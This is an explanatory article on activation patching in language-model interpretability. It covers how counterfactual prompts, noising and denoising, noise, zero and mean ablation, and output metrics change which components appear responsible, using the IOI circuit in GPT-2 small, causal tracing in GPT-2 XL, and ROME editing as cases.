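# How activation patching results depend on counterfactual inputs, metrics and task distribution

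## What does activation patching measure?

Activation patching is a method for finding which parts of a neural network are responsible for a given behavior. A researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies part of its internal state from one run into the other, and records how the output changes. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks into algorithms a person can follow, and most of the work concerns language models. Papers also call it causal tracing, interchange intervention or resample ablation. The experiment is easy to run, but its result depends on the two inputs, the part copied and how the researcher scores the output, so two careful studies of the same model can identify different parts as important.

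### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all the language models in this literature are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector. That vector is the starting value of the *residual stream* at the token's position. Every later layer adds its output to this running total. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel. Layers exchange information by reading from the stream and adding to it, and the stream itself does no processing.

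Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block. An *attention head* moves information between positions. At a given token, it assigns weights to that token and the earlier ones (it "attends" to them), reads from their residual streams in proportion to the weights, and writes the result into the stream at the given token's position. An *MLP block* passes the vector at each position separately through a layer of neurons. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into a *logit*, or raw score, for every token in its vocabulary, then turns these logits into probabilities for the next token. Much of the evidence on patching comes from GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that has 12 layers with 12 heads in each.

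An *activation* is the vector of numbers that part of the network produces on a particular input. A *component* is any part that a researcher can patch: a layer, a head, an MLP block, a single neuron, or a learned feature, which is a direction in activation space found by training a separate model.

Because the residual stream is a sum, what a head adds in layer 2 is still there in layer 9 unless something in between cancels it. Every later component can read it, so each component has, in effect, a direct connection, or *edge*, to each later one. Overwriting a head's output changes what all later components receive, whereas patching one edge changes what only one of them receives.

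### Three runs

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, explain the procedure with two landmarks.

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher saves its activations. The right answer is "Paris".
2. In the counterfactual run, the model reads "The Colosseum is in", for which the right answer is "Rome". Many papers call this prompt the corrupted one.
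3. In the patched run, the model reads "The Colosseum is in" again, but the researcher overwrites one component's activation with the value saved from the Eiffel Tower run. Everything after that component then computes as usual.

If the output of the third run shifts towards "Paris", the patched activation carried information that distinguishes the two landmarks. The researcher repeats the third run for each component of interest and plots the effects. Covering every attention head in GPT-2 small takes 144 runs.

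To put a number on "moves towards", take the *logit difference*: the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". Suppose, with invented figures, that it is 3 in the clean run, −3 in the counterfactual run and 0 in the patched run. The normalised effect is the share of the gap that the patch closes:

(patched − counterfactual) / (clean − counterfactual) = (0 − (−3)) / (3 − (−3)) = 3/6 = 0.5

A value of 1 means full restoration and 0 means no change. Values can fall outside this range because some components push the model away from the right answer. The fraction is still commonly used. For example, *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of how models answer multiple-choice questions, calls it "faithfulness", a term circuit researchers more often use for a test of a whole circuit.

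Effects need not add up to 1 across components, because a late component's saved activation already reflects the earlier components that fed into it. An effect of 0.5 therefore doesn't mean that the component accounts for half of the computation. Patching the entire residual stream at the final position after the last layer gives an effect of 1 by construction, so the result doesn't show how the model found Paris.

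### The score as a causal effect

The reasoning behind activation patching comes from causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for measuring how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate variable, the mediator. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) brought the method to language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, and explained it with an example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A drug gives patients headaches, the headaches lead them to take aspirin, and the aspirin has its own effect on their health. The drug therefore affects their health both directly and through the aspirin. In a language model, the change of prompt corresponds to the drug, and a neuron or attention head to the aspirin.

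Vig and colleagues studied gender bias. On the prompt "The nurse said that", the model's probability for "he" divided by its probability for "she" was about 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to about 13.1, and this change is the total effect of the edit. To measure one neuron's indirect effect, they kept "nurse" in the prompt and set only that neuron to the value it takes under "man". The effect for a given pair of prompts can be computed exactly because the same model can be run with and without the intervention, whereas a drug trial can't observe the same patient both with and without the drug.

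Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, write the score of a component like this (leaving out an expectation sign):

S(e, x, x_corr) = Y(x, M_e(x_corr)) − Y(x, M_e(x))

Here e is the component, x the clean prompt and x_corr the counterfactual prompt. M_e(x) is the activation that e produces on x. Y(x, m) is the output metric, for instance the logit difference, when the model runs on x with e's activation set to m. The second term is therefore the metric on the clean run, and the first is the metric on the same run with e's activation replaced by the one it produces on x_corr. *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey by Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), subtracts in the opposite order, which only flips the sign.

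This formula patches in the opposite direction from the landmark example. If placing the component's Colosseum activation in the Eiffel Tower run lowers the logit difference from 3 to 1, then S = 1 − 3 = −2, whose magnitude is a third of the gap of 6. This fraction need not equal the earlier 0.5, because the rest of the model is in a different state.

The score S depends on the counterfactual prompt as much as on its other two arguments. If e produces the same activation on both prompts, then M_e(x_corr) equals M_e(x) and the score is exactly zero, however heavily the model relies on e. For example, a head that registers that the sentence is in English would score zero when one prompt is about the Eiffel Tower and the other is about the Colosseum. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the reverse case, in which patching between "The Colosseum is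 in" and its Italian counterpart picks out where the model represents the language of the prompt but may miss the components that recall the fact. The score therefore measures a head's importance for the difference between two prompts, not its importance in general. This also makes the method precise, because whatever the prompts share drops out.

Méloux and colleagues conclude that a component's score S is a random variable rather than a fixed property of the component, because it depends on which x and x_corr are drawn. To generalize, researchers average S over many prompt pairs and keep the components whose average passes a threshold.

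### Noising and denoising

*Denoising* copies clean activations into the counterfactual run, and *noising* copies counterfactual activations into the clean run. Heimersheim and Nanda use a pair of toy circuits to show that the two are not symmetric. In both circuits, a component C receives input from A and B, and only C feeds the output. A and B are both on for the clean prompt and both off for the counterfactual prompt.

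| Run | State of A and B | C = A AND B | C = A OR B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | on, on | on | on |
| Counterfactual | off, off | off | off |
| Denoise A alone | on, off | off: no effect | on: behaviour restored |
| Noise A alone | off, on | off: behaviour broken | on: no effect |

Using only denoising, one component at a time, would miss both A and B in the AND gate, even though the circuit needs both. Using only noising would also miss both inputs in the OR gate, because either one is enough to produce the output.

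A positive noising result shows that the component's clean activation was *necessary* to maintain the behaviour while everything else stayed clean. A positive denoising result shows that it was *sufficient* to restore the behaviour in the counterfactual run. Neither result implies the other, and a null result from either method is only weak evidence that the component does nothing.

A component can be sufficient under denoising and still depend on earlier components. In another toy example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer turns the combination into the answer. With random words as the counterfactual, denoising the neuron alone restores "Prize", because its saved activation already includes the head's contribution. Denoising the head alone has no effect,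 even though the model needs the head to produce the answer. Noising identifies the head, the neuron and both word embeddings, while denoising identifies a cross-section of the circuit through which all the relevant information passes.

In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda regards showing that an activation is sufficient as much stronger evidence than showing that it matters. This seems right when the claim is that the activation contains the key information. But sufficiency is the wrong test for finding everything the model uses whenever there are AND gates.

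Transformers add vectors together, so many cases are neither AND nor OR. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) define a third kind, the ADDER gate, in which each input contributes its own share. They prove that noising and denoising both recover complete ADDER gates, but only noising recovers complete AND gates and only denoising recovers complete OR gates. Most methods for finding circuits rely on noising, they observe, so those methods tend to miss redundancy.

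### The IOI circuit

This literature repeatedly uses *indirect object identification* (IOI) as a test case. After "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues chose the task for *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) because a short rule solves it: find the names, discard any that occurs twice, and output the remaining name.

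Wang and colleagues built their prompts from 15 *templates*, fixed sentence frames with slots for two names and usually a place and an object. Each template comes in two name orders, ABBA ("Mary and John ... John ... Mary") and BABA ("John and Mary ... John ... Mary"), where A is the indirect object and B is the subject, who appears twice. The names came from a list of 100 English first names, and every word that filled a slot was a single token, which keeps positions aligned within a template. Across 100,000 of these prompts, GPT-2 small gave A a higher logit than B 99.3% of the time, and the mean logit difference was 3.56. For the counterfactual, they filled the same templates with three unrelated names (the ABC prompts), so that no name repeats and no answer is right.

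In this literature, a *circuit* is a subset of components or edges said to carry out a given behaviour. Wang and colleagues invented *path patching* to find a circuit for IOI. On an IOI prompt, they replaced one head's contribution to a chosen receiver with its value from an ABC prompt, and let the change pass through the residual stream and the MLP blocks but not through other heads. They took a large drop in logit difference as a sign that the connection mattered. They first found the heads that directly affect the logits, then the heads that affect those, working back towards the input. They found 26 heads in seven classes. In the table, "9.6" means head 6 of layer 9, counting from zero.

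| Class | Heads | Role on IOI prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the subject to the token after it |
| Duplicate Token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Give the same signal by another route, with the Previous Token heads' output |
| S-Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Carry the signal to the last position and steer the Name Movers off the subject |
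| Name Mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to the remaining name and raise its logit |
| Negative Name Mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup Name Mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Compensate when the Name Movers are missing |

The S-Inhibition heads carry two sorts of information: which name repeats, and where its first occurrence stands. Position turned out to matter more.

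Plain patching gives a coarser view of the same process. Nanda took "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" as the clean prompt, changed the second "John" to "Mary" for the counterfactual, and denoised the residual stream one layer and one position at a time. In the early layers, only the position of the second subject had an effect. Around layers 7 and 8, the effect jumped to the final position, which is consistent with the layers of the S-Inhibition heads. The plot shows where the information travels, but not what the model does with it. Nanda points out that the plot would look the same if a head in layer 7 or 8 carried only the name "John" to the final position and later layers compared it with the earlier names. The experiment also couldn't show how the model detects that the next word should be a name, because both prompts call for one.

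The main test of a circuit is *faithfulness*, which is how closely the model's output on the task matches the original when the researcher ablates everything outside the circuit. *Ablating* an activation means replacing it to remove information. Wang and colleagues replaced each head's activation, at every position outside the circuit, with its average over ABC prompts from the same template. The logit difference came within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, so the circuit kept 87% of the performance. They left all the MLP blocks intact, so the 87% reflects the MLP blocks as well as the circuit's 26 heads. Knocking out every MLP block after the first layer makes the model unable to do the task.

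Faithfulness did not settle which heads belong in the circuit, because a smaller version without the Backup and Negative Name Movers also came within 0.1 of the full model. Wang and colleagues therefore added two criteria. *Minimality* requires that each head make some difference. Every head passed, though some had an effect of only about 1% of the original logit difference. *Completeness* requires that the circuit and the full model respond alike when the researcher removes the same heads from both. They did so for random sets of heads and for whole classes, but a greedy search for counterexamples found sets where the two differed by as much as 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The paper reports that the circuit fails this test.

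The backup heads are an OR gate found in the wild. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three Name Movers together, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. Chen and colleagues later looked for gates of all three kinds in GPT-2 small on IOI. They sorted edges by whether noising, denoising or both had found them, then deleted either one or two edges into the same component:

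- Among edges that only noising had found, deleting one did about as much damage as deleting two.
- Among edges that only denoising had found, deleting one did very little.
- Among edges that both had found, deleting two did clearly more damage than deleting one.

AND, OR and ADDER gates would produce this pattern. The OR gates almost always joined heads with the same function, while the AND gates typically joined heads with different functions. A noising circuit much larger than the denoising circuit would make ADDER edges look like AND edges, so Chen and colleagues gave both circuits the same number of edges.

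### The choices every study makes

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) re-tested the IOI circuit and found that its scores varied widely with the method. They break an ablation experiment into six choices and add the output metric as a seventh. No two of the seven well-known studies they compared made the same six choices. The prompts under study and the counterfactual prompts also belong on the list. The last column shows what Wang and colleagues did for IOI. Where it has two entries, they used one method to find the circuit and another to test it.

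| Choice | Common options | IOI study |
|---|---|---|
| Task distribution (the prompts, with their frequencies) | One template or many, natural text | 15 templates, two name orders |
| Counterfactual prompt | One word swapped, several words replaced, unrelated text | Three unrelated names |
| Granularity | Layers, heads, MLP blocks, neurons, learned features | Heads |
| What the patch alters | A component's whole output, one edge, one path | Paths to find, whole outputs to test |
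| Replacement value | Activation from another prompt, average, zero, noise | Another prompt to find, average to test |
| Token positions | All, or selected ones | Selected |
| Direction | Noising, denoising | Noising |
| Set patched, when testing a circuit | The circuit, or everything outside it | Everything outside it |
| Output metric | Logit difference, probability, accuracy, distance between full output distributions | Logit difference |

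## How does the choice of counterfactual prompt decide what is found?

Because a component scores zero when its activation is the same on both prompts, a researcher who chooses the counterfactual also chooses which components the experiment can find. Heimersheim and Nanda give three ways to alter a prompt about the Colosseum:

- Replacing the Colosseum with the Louvre locates the components that handle the landmark and recall where it is.
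- Translating the prompt into Italian locates where the model represents the language.
- Replacing "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "The Colosseum is in the country of" locates the components that select which fact about the Colosseum to retrieve.

All three are part of the computation that produces "Rome", but each experiment varies one part and holds the rest fixed, and the fixed parts can be essential too. For example, "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" both name a politician and are both completed by a country. Patching between them will miss a component that represents either of these shared facts, even if the model couldn't answer without it.

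### A model with two components

Suppose a model's output is 2 × (name order) + 1 × (name identity). Name order is +1 if the names are in the same order as in the clean prompt and −1 if they are reversed. Name identity is +1 for the original pair of names and −1 for a different pair. Both are +1 on the clean prompt, so the clean output is 2 + 1 = 3. Component P writes the order term and component N writes the identity term. The table shows what happens when a researcher noises one component at a time.

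| Counterfactual | Its own output | Effect of noising P | Effect of noising N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order reversed, same names | −1 | −4 | 0 |
| Same order, different names | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| Both changed | −3 | −4 | −2 |

Reversing the order doesn't reveal N, and changing the names doesn't reveal P. Normalising makes this worse, because P accounts for the whole gap of 4 between the clean and counterfactual outputs in the first row, and N accounts for the whole gap of 2 in the second. Two researchers who ran one experiment each could both report that a single component explains the whole behaviour, but name different components. Changing both the order and the names reveals P and N, but it can't show which of them carries the order.

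Part of GPT-2 small closely resembles this toy model. Wang and colleagues patched the four S-Inhibition heads together, using counterfactuals that separately changed which name repeats and where it first appears. The clean prompt in this table has the names in the order John, Mary, John, so the answer is "Mary". The last column gives the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

| Names in the counterfactual | Position of the repeated name | Repeated name | Logit difference after patching |
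|---|---|---|---|
| John, Mary, John (no change) | Original | Original | 3.55 |
| Alice, Bob, Alice | Original | Unrelated | 2.45 |
| Mary, John, Mary | Original | Swapped | 1.77 |
| Mary, John, John | Reversed | Original | −0.99 |
| Alice, Bob, Bob | Reversed | Unrelated | −1.96 |
| John, Mary, Mary | Reversed | Swapped | −3.16 |

Wang and colleagues found that 2.31 × (position) + 0.99 × (name) approximates these results, with a mean error of 7% of the baseline. Position is 1 or −1. Name is 1 for the original name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the swapped name. The effect of position is therefore about twice that of name, as in the toy model, although here the same four heads carry both signals.

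The measured importance of these heads depends on the counterfactual. Patching them lowers the logit difference by 1.10 with Alice, Bob, Alice as the counterfactual, and by 6.71, about six times as much, with John, Mary, Mary. The choice of counterfactual matters even more for the Induction and Duplicate Token heads, which feed the S-Inhibition heads. When Wang and colleagues patched these earlier heads from prompts with an altered position, the drop was at least 88% of the drop from patching the S-Inhibition heads, but it was less than 8% when they used different names in the same positions. A study that only changed the names would probably have left the Induction and Duplicate Token heads out of the circuit.

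### Which name to change

One of two especially common counterfactuals in work on IOI replaces the second mention of the subject with the indirect object, so that "John gave a drink to" becomes "Mary gave a drink to". This is still a valid IOI prompt, but the answer is now "John". Both prompts have the same two names in the same places in the first clause, and both repeat one name. A head that signalled only that some name had repeated would therefore have the same activation on both prompts and score zero.

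The other is the ABC prompt, with three unrelated names. It keeps the grammar, the place, the object and the need for a name, but removes the repetition and both original names. Wang and colleagues computed their averages over ABC prompts because an average over ordinary IOI prompts would have preserved the information that a name is duplicated, which the model can use for the task.

Even the label "ABC" is ambiguous. In *MIB*, a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) use it for a prompt in which only the second subject changes. In their example, the first clause names Nick and John, and the counterfactual changes "Nick offered a nail to" into "Bob offered a nail to". This removes the repetition but leaves both candidate answers in the prompt. Components that represent the names "Nick" and "John" in the first clause therefore have identical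 activations in the two runs, which they wouldn't with three new names. Mueller and colleagues say that the counterfactual largely defines the task. If it replaces a name with a random one, the experiment studies how the model chooses the indirect object over a random name, not how it produces the indirect object at all.

Zhang and Nanda measured how much the choice of token matters. They denoised each attention head of GPT-2 small in turn, averaged over 500 IOI prompts, and counted a head as detected if its effect lay at least two standard deviations from the mean. With logit difference as the metric, they detected these heads:

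| Names changed | Heads that help | Heads that hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Second subject, replaced with the indirect object | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| First subject and indirect object, replaced with random names | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 10.7, 11.10 |

Changing the second subject identified an Induction head, three of the four S-Inhibition heads and only one of the three Name Movers. Changing the other two names identified all three Name Movers and no S-Inhibition heads. Only three of the nine heads were identified by both changes.

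According to Zhang and Nanda, the two changes trace different information. Swapping the second subject traces the value or position of the indirect object, while replacing the names in the first clause highlights where the model processes their values. The direction of patching probably contributes too. Suppose the names in the first clause are replaced with "Alice and Bob". Denoising an S-Inhibition head may steer the Name Movers back to the second name, but that name is now "Bob", so the logits of "Mary" and "John" hardly change. Noising the same head could still hurt performance, because "Mary" is present in the clean run and the Name Movers can be steered away from it.

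The two lists are compatible, since every head in them belongs to the circuit that Wang and colleagues found with path patching, and a head that missed the threshold may still have had some effect. But either list alone would give a poor account of IOI, because one includes almost none of the heads that copy the answer and the other includes none of the heads that select it. Zhang and Nanda recommend corrupting different tokens when the task allows it.

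### Moving the letter or moving the answer

Multiple-choice questions raise the same problem, because a model has to both find the right option and output its letter. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* used two counterfactuals to separate these steps in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. For example, a question about a white object might have "white" as option A and "black" as option C. Both counterfactuals change the right letter from A to C. One swaps the letters, so "white" stays first in the list but is labelled C. The other swaps the contents, so the letters stay in order and "white" moves down to C.

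The experiment denoised the residual stream at the line break after an option. The two prompts pair letters with contents differently, so the saved activation could go after the option with the same content or after the option with the same letter. The researchers tried both. They also tried a narrower patch that changed only one direction in the activation, which they had found with a *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained to predict from the activation whether the model would choose that option. Each patch's score is the share of the gap in the correct letter's logit that it closed.

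| Patch | Matched by | Llama, letters swapped | Llama, contents swapped | Qwen, letters swapped | Qwen, contents swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | Content | 1.02 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Whole activation | Letter | 0.94 | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Probe direction | Content | −0.01 | −0.28 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Probe direction | Letter | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.38 |

When the counterfactual swaps contents instead of letters, the score for the whole activation matched by letter falls from 0.94 to 0.18 in Llama but rises from 0.72 to 0.91 in Qwen. Because the two models shift in opposite directions, no general correction could convert a result from one counterfactual into a result for the other.

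The probe direction behaves more consistently. In both models and under both counterfactuals, it has a clear effect when matched by letter and almost no effect or a negative one when matched by content. Agreement across all four comparisons is better evidence for a signal tied to the letter than any one of them alone.

The paper argues that the model first chooses an option and later attaches the letter. Probes could decode the winning option's position right after the last option, but could decode the letter only near the end of the prompt. A further patching test, which used a probe for the winning option, found a negligible effect at the end of the options and a large one at the opening bracket just before the answer. The evidence for the later stage is therefore causal, but the evidence for the early choice comes mostly from probes, which can detect information without establishing that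 the model uses it. The results also come from two fairly small models and a single prompt format.

A badly matched contrast can prevent a method from finding the features behind a behaviour. *CircuitSteer* (2026) looks for circuits of learned features by comparing prompts that show a behaviour with a set of contrast prompts, then uses the circuit to build vectors that steer the model's behaviour. In a test on Google's Gemma-2-2B, the researchers varied only the contrast prompts. On a multiple-choice sycophancy task, steering had no effect when they replaced the contrast prompts with general text from Wikipedia or the web. This text lacked the multiple-choice format, so the method couldn't isolate the features specific to sycophancy.

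On a toxicity task, using web text as the contrast produced a very different circuit. Its Jaccard index with the original was only 0.07 (the number of edges the two circuits share, divided by the number found in either). Yet the steering vectors still worked and remained fairly similar, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.60. Changing the contrast can therefore replace nearly all of a circuit's edges while steering remains effective.

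### Joining single effects into a circuit

A circuit diagram joins many separate patching results. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) argues that counterfactual dependence is not transitive, so even if patching A changes B and patching B changes the output, it doesn't follow that A changes the output through B.

In the standard example, a boulder rolls down a mountain, and a hiker sees it, ducks and survives. The hiker's survival depends on ducking, and ducking depends on the boulder. But survival doesn't depend on the boulder, since without it the hiker would have lived anyway.

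The same thing can happen in a network. Suppose B copies A, and the output is B − A. When A is 1, B is 1 and the output is 0. Setting B alone to 0 changes the output to −1, so the output depends on B, which depends on A. But setting A to 0 also sets B to 0, so the output stays at 0. As in the boulder example, A affects the output by two routes, and the effects cancel.

Mueller cites two conditions from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern that together would rule this out: A can bring about every value B can take, and B lies on every path from A to the output. Heads and neurons in transformers will rarely meet these conditions, because many components influence B at once and the residual stream offers routes around it. An entire residual stream vector could lie on every path, but it is much harder to interpret.

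Mueller concludes that researchers should by default read each edge as a claim about only the two nodes it connects. How much this affects a published circuit depends on how the researchers measured its edges. Wang and colleagues scored each path by its effect on the final logit difference, so their edges also describe effects on the model's output. But a head's effect through one path may differ from its total effect, because other paths may cancel it.

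Using different counterfactuals for different edges can also make separate effects look like a chain. For example, the S-Inhibition heads carry both a name and a position. If a researcher found an edge into them by changing names and an edge out of them by changing positions, both edges could be real, but the information entering through the first might play no part in the effect of the second. To support a chain, the experiments have to trace the same difference between prompts along every edge.

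Keeping only components that affect the output can leave out how the model builds its intermediate results. Mueller gives an example from Pythia 70M, a small language model. An earlier circuit for continuing numbered lists contained a layer 3 feature that promotes the next item, but no edges led into it. Mueller repeated the search with that feature's activation as the metric instead of the logit difference, and found a chain from features for particular numbers, to features for sequences of numbers, to features for increasing sequences. The search also returned features for a citation format that happened to be common in the data. This is a single case with hand-labelled features, but it shows the trade-off in measuring local effects, which explain more of the computation but also bring in more irrelevant features.

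Noising one component at a time also misses causes that are each sufficient alone, as in the OR gates described earlier.

### Stating the contrast

A result that depends on the counterfactual is a problem only if a researcher reports it without stating the counterfactual. One pair of prompts is not enough to show that "these heads perform IOI." The narrower claim that they carry the position of the repeated name can be tested by changing the position and keeping the name. Wang and colleagues could separate the 2.31 from the 0.99 only because their counterfactuals differed.

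Heimersheim and Nanda advise researchers to keep track of what each counterfactual changes and what it leaves unchanged. For exploration, they recommend small changes, which help identify what each component tracks. In their "Nobel Peace" example, replacing only "Nobel" and then only "Peace" would show which component depends on which word. To confirm a proposed circuit, they recommend a wide range of prompts that varies everything the circuit is supposed to handle. *MIB* similarly fixes the counterfactuals for every prompt in advance when comparing methods.

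Patching effects are easiest to interpret with templates, because the researcher has written both prompts and knows exactly how they differ. Two passages of ordinary text can differ in topic, length, format and much else, which makes it far harder to tell which difference caused an effect.

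## What changes when activations are replaced by noise, zeros or averages?

Writing a matched counterfactual for every prompt takes work, and for some behaviours no good match exists. Researchers often add random noise to the clean prompt instead, or overwrite a component's activation with zeros or an average. Each of these methods removes information but also adds new values that the rest of the model has to compute with, so none of them is neutral.

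| Method | What the researcher does | What it removes | What it keeps or adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noising | Adds random noise to the embeddings (input vectors) of key tokens | Most of what identifies the token, including its type | Keeps the rest of the prompt; adds a vector that matches no word |
| Symmetric token replacement | Swaps key tokens for related ones of equal length | Only what differs between the two | Keeps what they share; adds the second token's identity |
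| Zero ablation | Sets the activation to zero | All of the component's output, including any part that never varies | Adds a value that later layers may never normally receive |
| Mean ablation | Sets the activation to its average over many prompts | What varies between those prompts | Keeps what they have in common; the average may match no real prompt |
| Resample ablation | Copies the activation from another prompt | What is specific to the current prompt | Keeps what the prompts share; adds details of the other prompt |

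Replacing "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum" is a symmetric token replacement, and the prompt is still about a landmark. If enough noise is added to the same tokens, the model may no longer detect a landmark.

### Tracing facts in GPT-2 XL

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced the noise method, which they called causal tracing, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They used it to find where GPT-2 XL (48 layers, 1.5 billion parameters) recalls facts such as the Space Needle being in Seattle. They took 1,000 prompts that the model completed correctly and added noise to the tokens naming the subject, at three times the standard deviation of the model's token embeddings. This cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to about 8.5%. They then restored clean activations and measured how much of the probability came back.

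Restoring the residual stream at a single layer on the last token of the subject recovered up to 8.7 percentage points, at layer 15. Restoring late layers at the last token of the prompt also had strong effects, as expected so close to the output. Restoring a single MLP block had almost no effect, so Meng and colleagues restored ten neighbouring blocks at a time. The number of blocks restored together itself affects the result. The MLP effect peaked at 6.6 points on the last subject token, compared with 1.6 points for attention there. They hypothesised that MLP blocks in the middle layers recall facts about a subject as the model processes the last token of its name.

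They also tried uniform noise and noise matched to the mean and covariance of real embeddings, which had smaller effects that were still large enough to trace. Noise of only one standard deviation did so little damage that there was hardly anything to restore. But these checks all compared one kind of noise with another.

Zhang and Nanda compared adding noise to a prompt's subject with replacing it with another real subject. They built 145 pairs of prompts with equal lengths and different answers from Meng and colleagues' data, and restored five MLP blocks at a time on the last subject token. The effect of restoring them peaked clearly around layer 16 under noise, but the peak barely stood out under token replacement, whether they measured probability or logit difference. When they varied the number of blocks restored at once, the peak was two to five times higher under noise.

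They do not conclude that the noise result is an illusion, and part of the gap may reflect a real contribution that token replacement hides. Two landmarks have much in common, so an MLP block that helps the model recognise a landmark would score low under token replacement and higher under noise.

Noise does not always give the sharper peak. Zhang and Nanda gave GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, two solved arithmetic problems followed by a third to complete. They corrupted the numbers in the third, using either noise or token replacement, and restored one MLP block at a time on the last token. For addition and subtraction, the effects were up to four times more concentrated under token replacement than under noise, while for multiplication the two methods nearly agreed. Because the difference varies by task, no fixed factor can be used to scale down a peak found with noise.

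### Does tracing predict where to edit?

Meng and colleagues used their tracing results to decide where to edit facts. Their editing method, ROME, changes the weights of one MLP block so that the model gives a new answer, for example that the Space Needle is in Paris. The edits worked well, which seemed to support the claim that tracing had located the facts.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) compared the tracing effect at a layer with the success of a ROME edit there, for each of 652 facts that GPT-J knew. The correlation was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, the default edit layer for this model, and near zero at most layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

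ROME left little variation for tracing to explain, because its average success was above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last. But they also tested other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across all of these, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

The link between tracing results and edit success was clearest when the edit had to make the model give the right answer to a noised subject. Hase and colleagues attribute the link to the noised input, since changing the target or the direction of the edit made little difference. So the tracing results were most useful for predicting edits under the same artificial condition that had produced them, and even there they added only about 3 points.

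These results don't show that tracing found the wrong layers. Hase and colleagues argue that tracing tests where the model carries a fact, while editing tests where a change would best override it, and that an edit may override a fact from a layer that doesn't store it. If so, a successful edit is weak evidence that the edited layer stores the fact.

### Signs that noise disrupts the model

IOI is a better task for detecting damage because Wang and colleagues had already worked out what many of the heads do. Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second mention of the subject in two ways, by adding noise to it and by replacing it with the indirect object.

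Head 0.10, a Duplicate Token head that normally helps with the task, appeared to *hurt* performance under noise but not under token replacement. Two of the three output metrics showed this harm clearly. The head's attention pattern explains the result, because adding noise to the second "John" made the head mostly stop attending to the first. Heads in the first layer are especially vulnerable to noise because they read the noised embedding directly.

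On clean prompts, the Name Mover heads gave an average of 0.58 of their attention to the indirect object. Token replacement preserved this pattern but swapped the roles of the two names. With noise, the heads gave 0.26 to the indirect object and 0.21 to the subject. An undamaged model might also divide its attention almost evenly if it lacked information about which name was repeated, so this split doesn't prove that noise damaged the model.

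Restoring the S-Inhibition heads gave stronger evidence. These heads direct the Name Movers' attention, so restoring their clean activations should repair most of the behaviour. With token replacement, this raised the normalised logit difference to 1.04, where 1 is full recovery, and the Name Movers' attention nearly returned to normal. With noise, the logit difference reached only 0.49 and the attention stayed wrong. Zhang and Nanda suspect that corrupted information was still reaching the Name Movers by other routes, and they call the evidence tentative.

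Noise also performed worse on the greater-than task, in which GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17" with a later year. Measured by logit difference, token replacement identified five helpful heads. Earlier studies had also found four of them. Noise identified only two of those four and marked three other heads as harmful. Zhang and Nanda recommend token replacement wherever possible, and noise only when the tokens don't align or no comparable token exists.

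Researchers who use noise must also choose its amplitude. Méloux and colleagues varied the amplitude from 0.01 to 5 in GPT-2 small, searched for circuits at each setting, and measured the overlap between pairs of circuits with the Jaccard index. The overlap varied most, relative to its mean, near an amplitude of 0.2. They argue that changing the amplitude changes the question, because small and large disturbances may act through different components. They recommend testing a range of amplitudes and reporting how the circuit changes, since a single setting can't show whether the result is stable. The value of 0.2 comes from one small model and may not apply to others.

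### The least damaging constant

Ablation has the same problem as noise. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) separates two reasons why replacing an activation hurts performance. *Deletion* means that the model loses information about the current prompt, and only this effect reflects what the component was contributing. *Spoofing* means that the new value misleads later components. It may make the prompt resemble a different one, or it may be inconsistent with the rest of the model's state in a way that never happened in training.

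Their remedy is to replace the activation with whichever constant does the least harm:

a* = argmin over a of E[ L( M_A(X, a), M(X) ) ]

X is a prompt from the task distribution, and M(X) is the full model's output. M_A(X, a) is the output when component A is fixed at the value a, and the loss L measures how far apart the two outputs are. There is no formula for a*, so Li and Janson start from the average activation and improve it by gradient descent.

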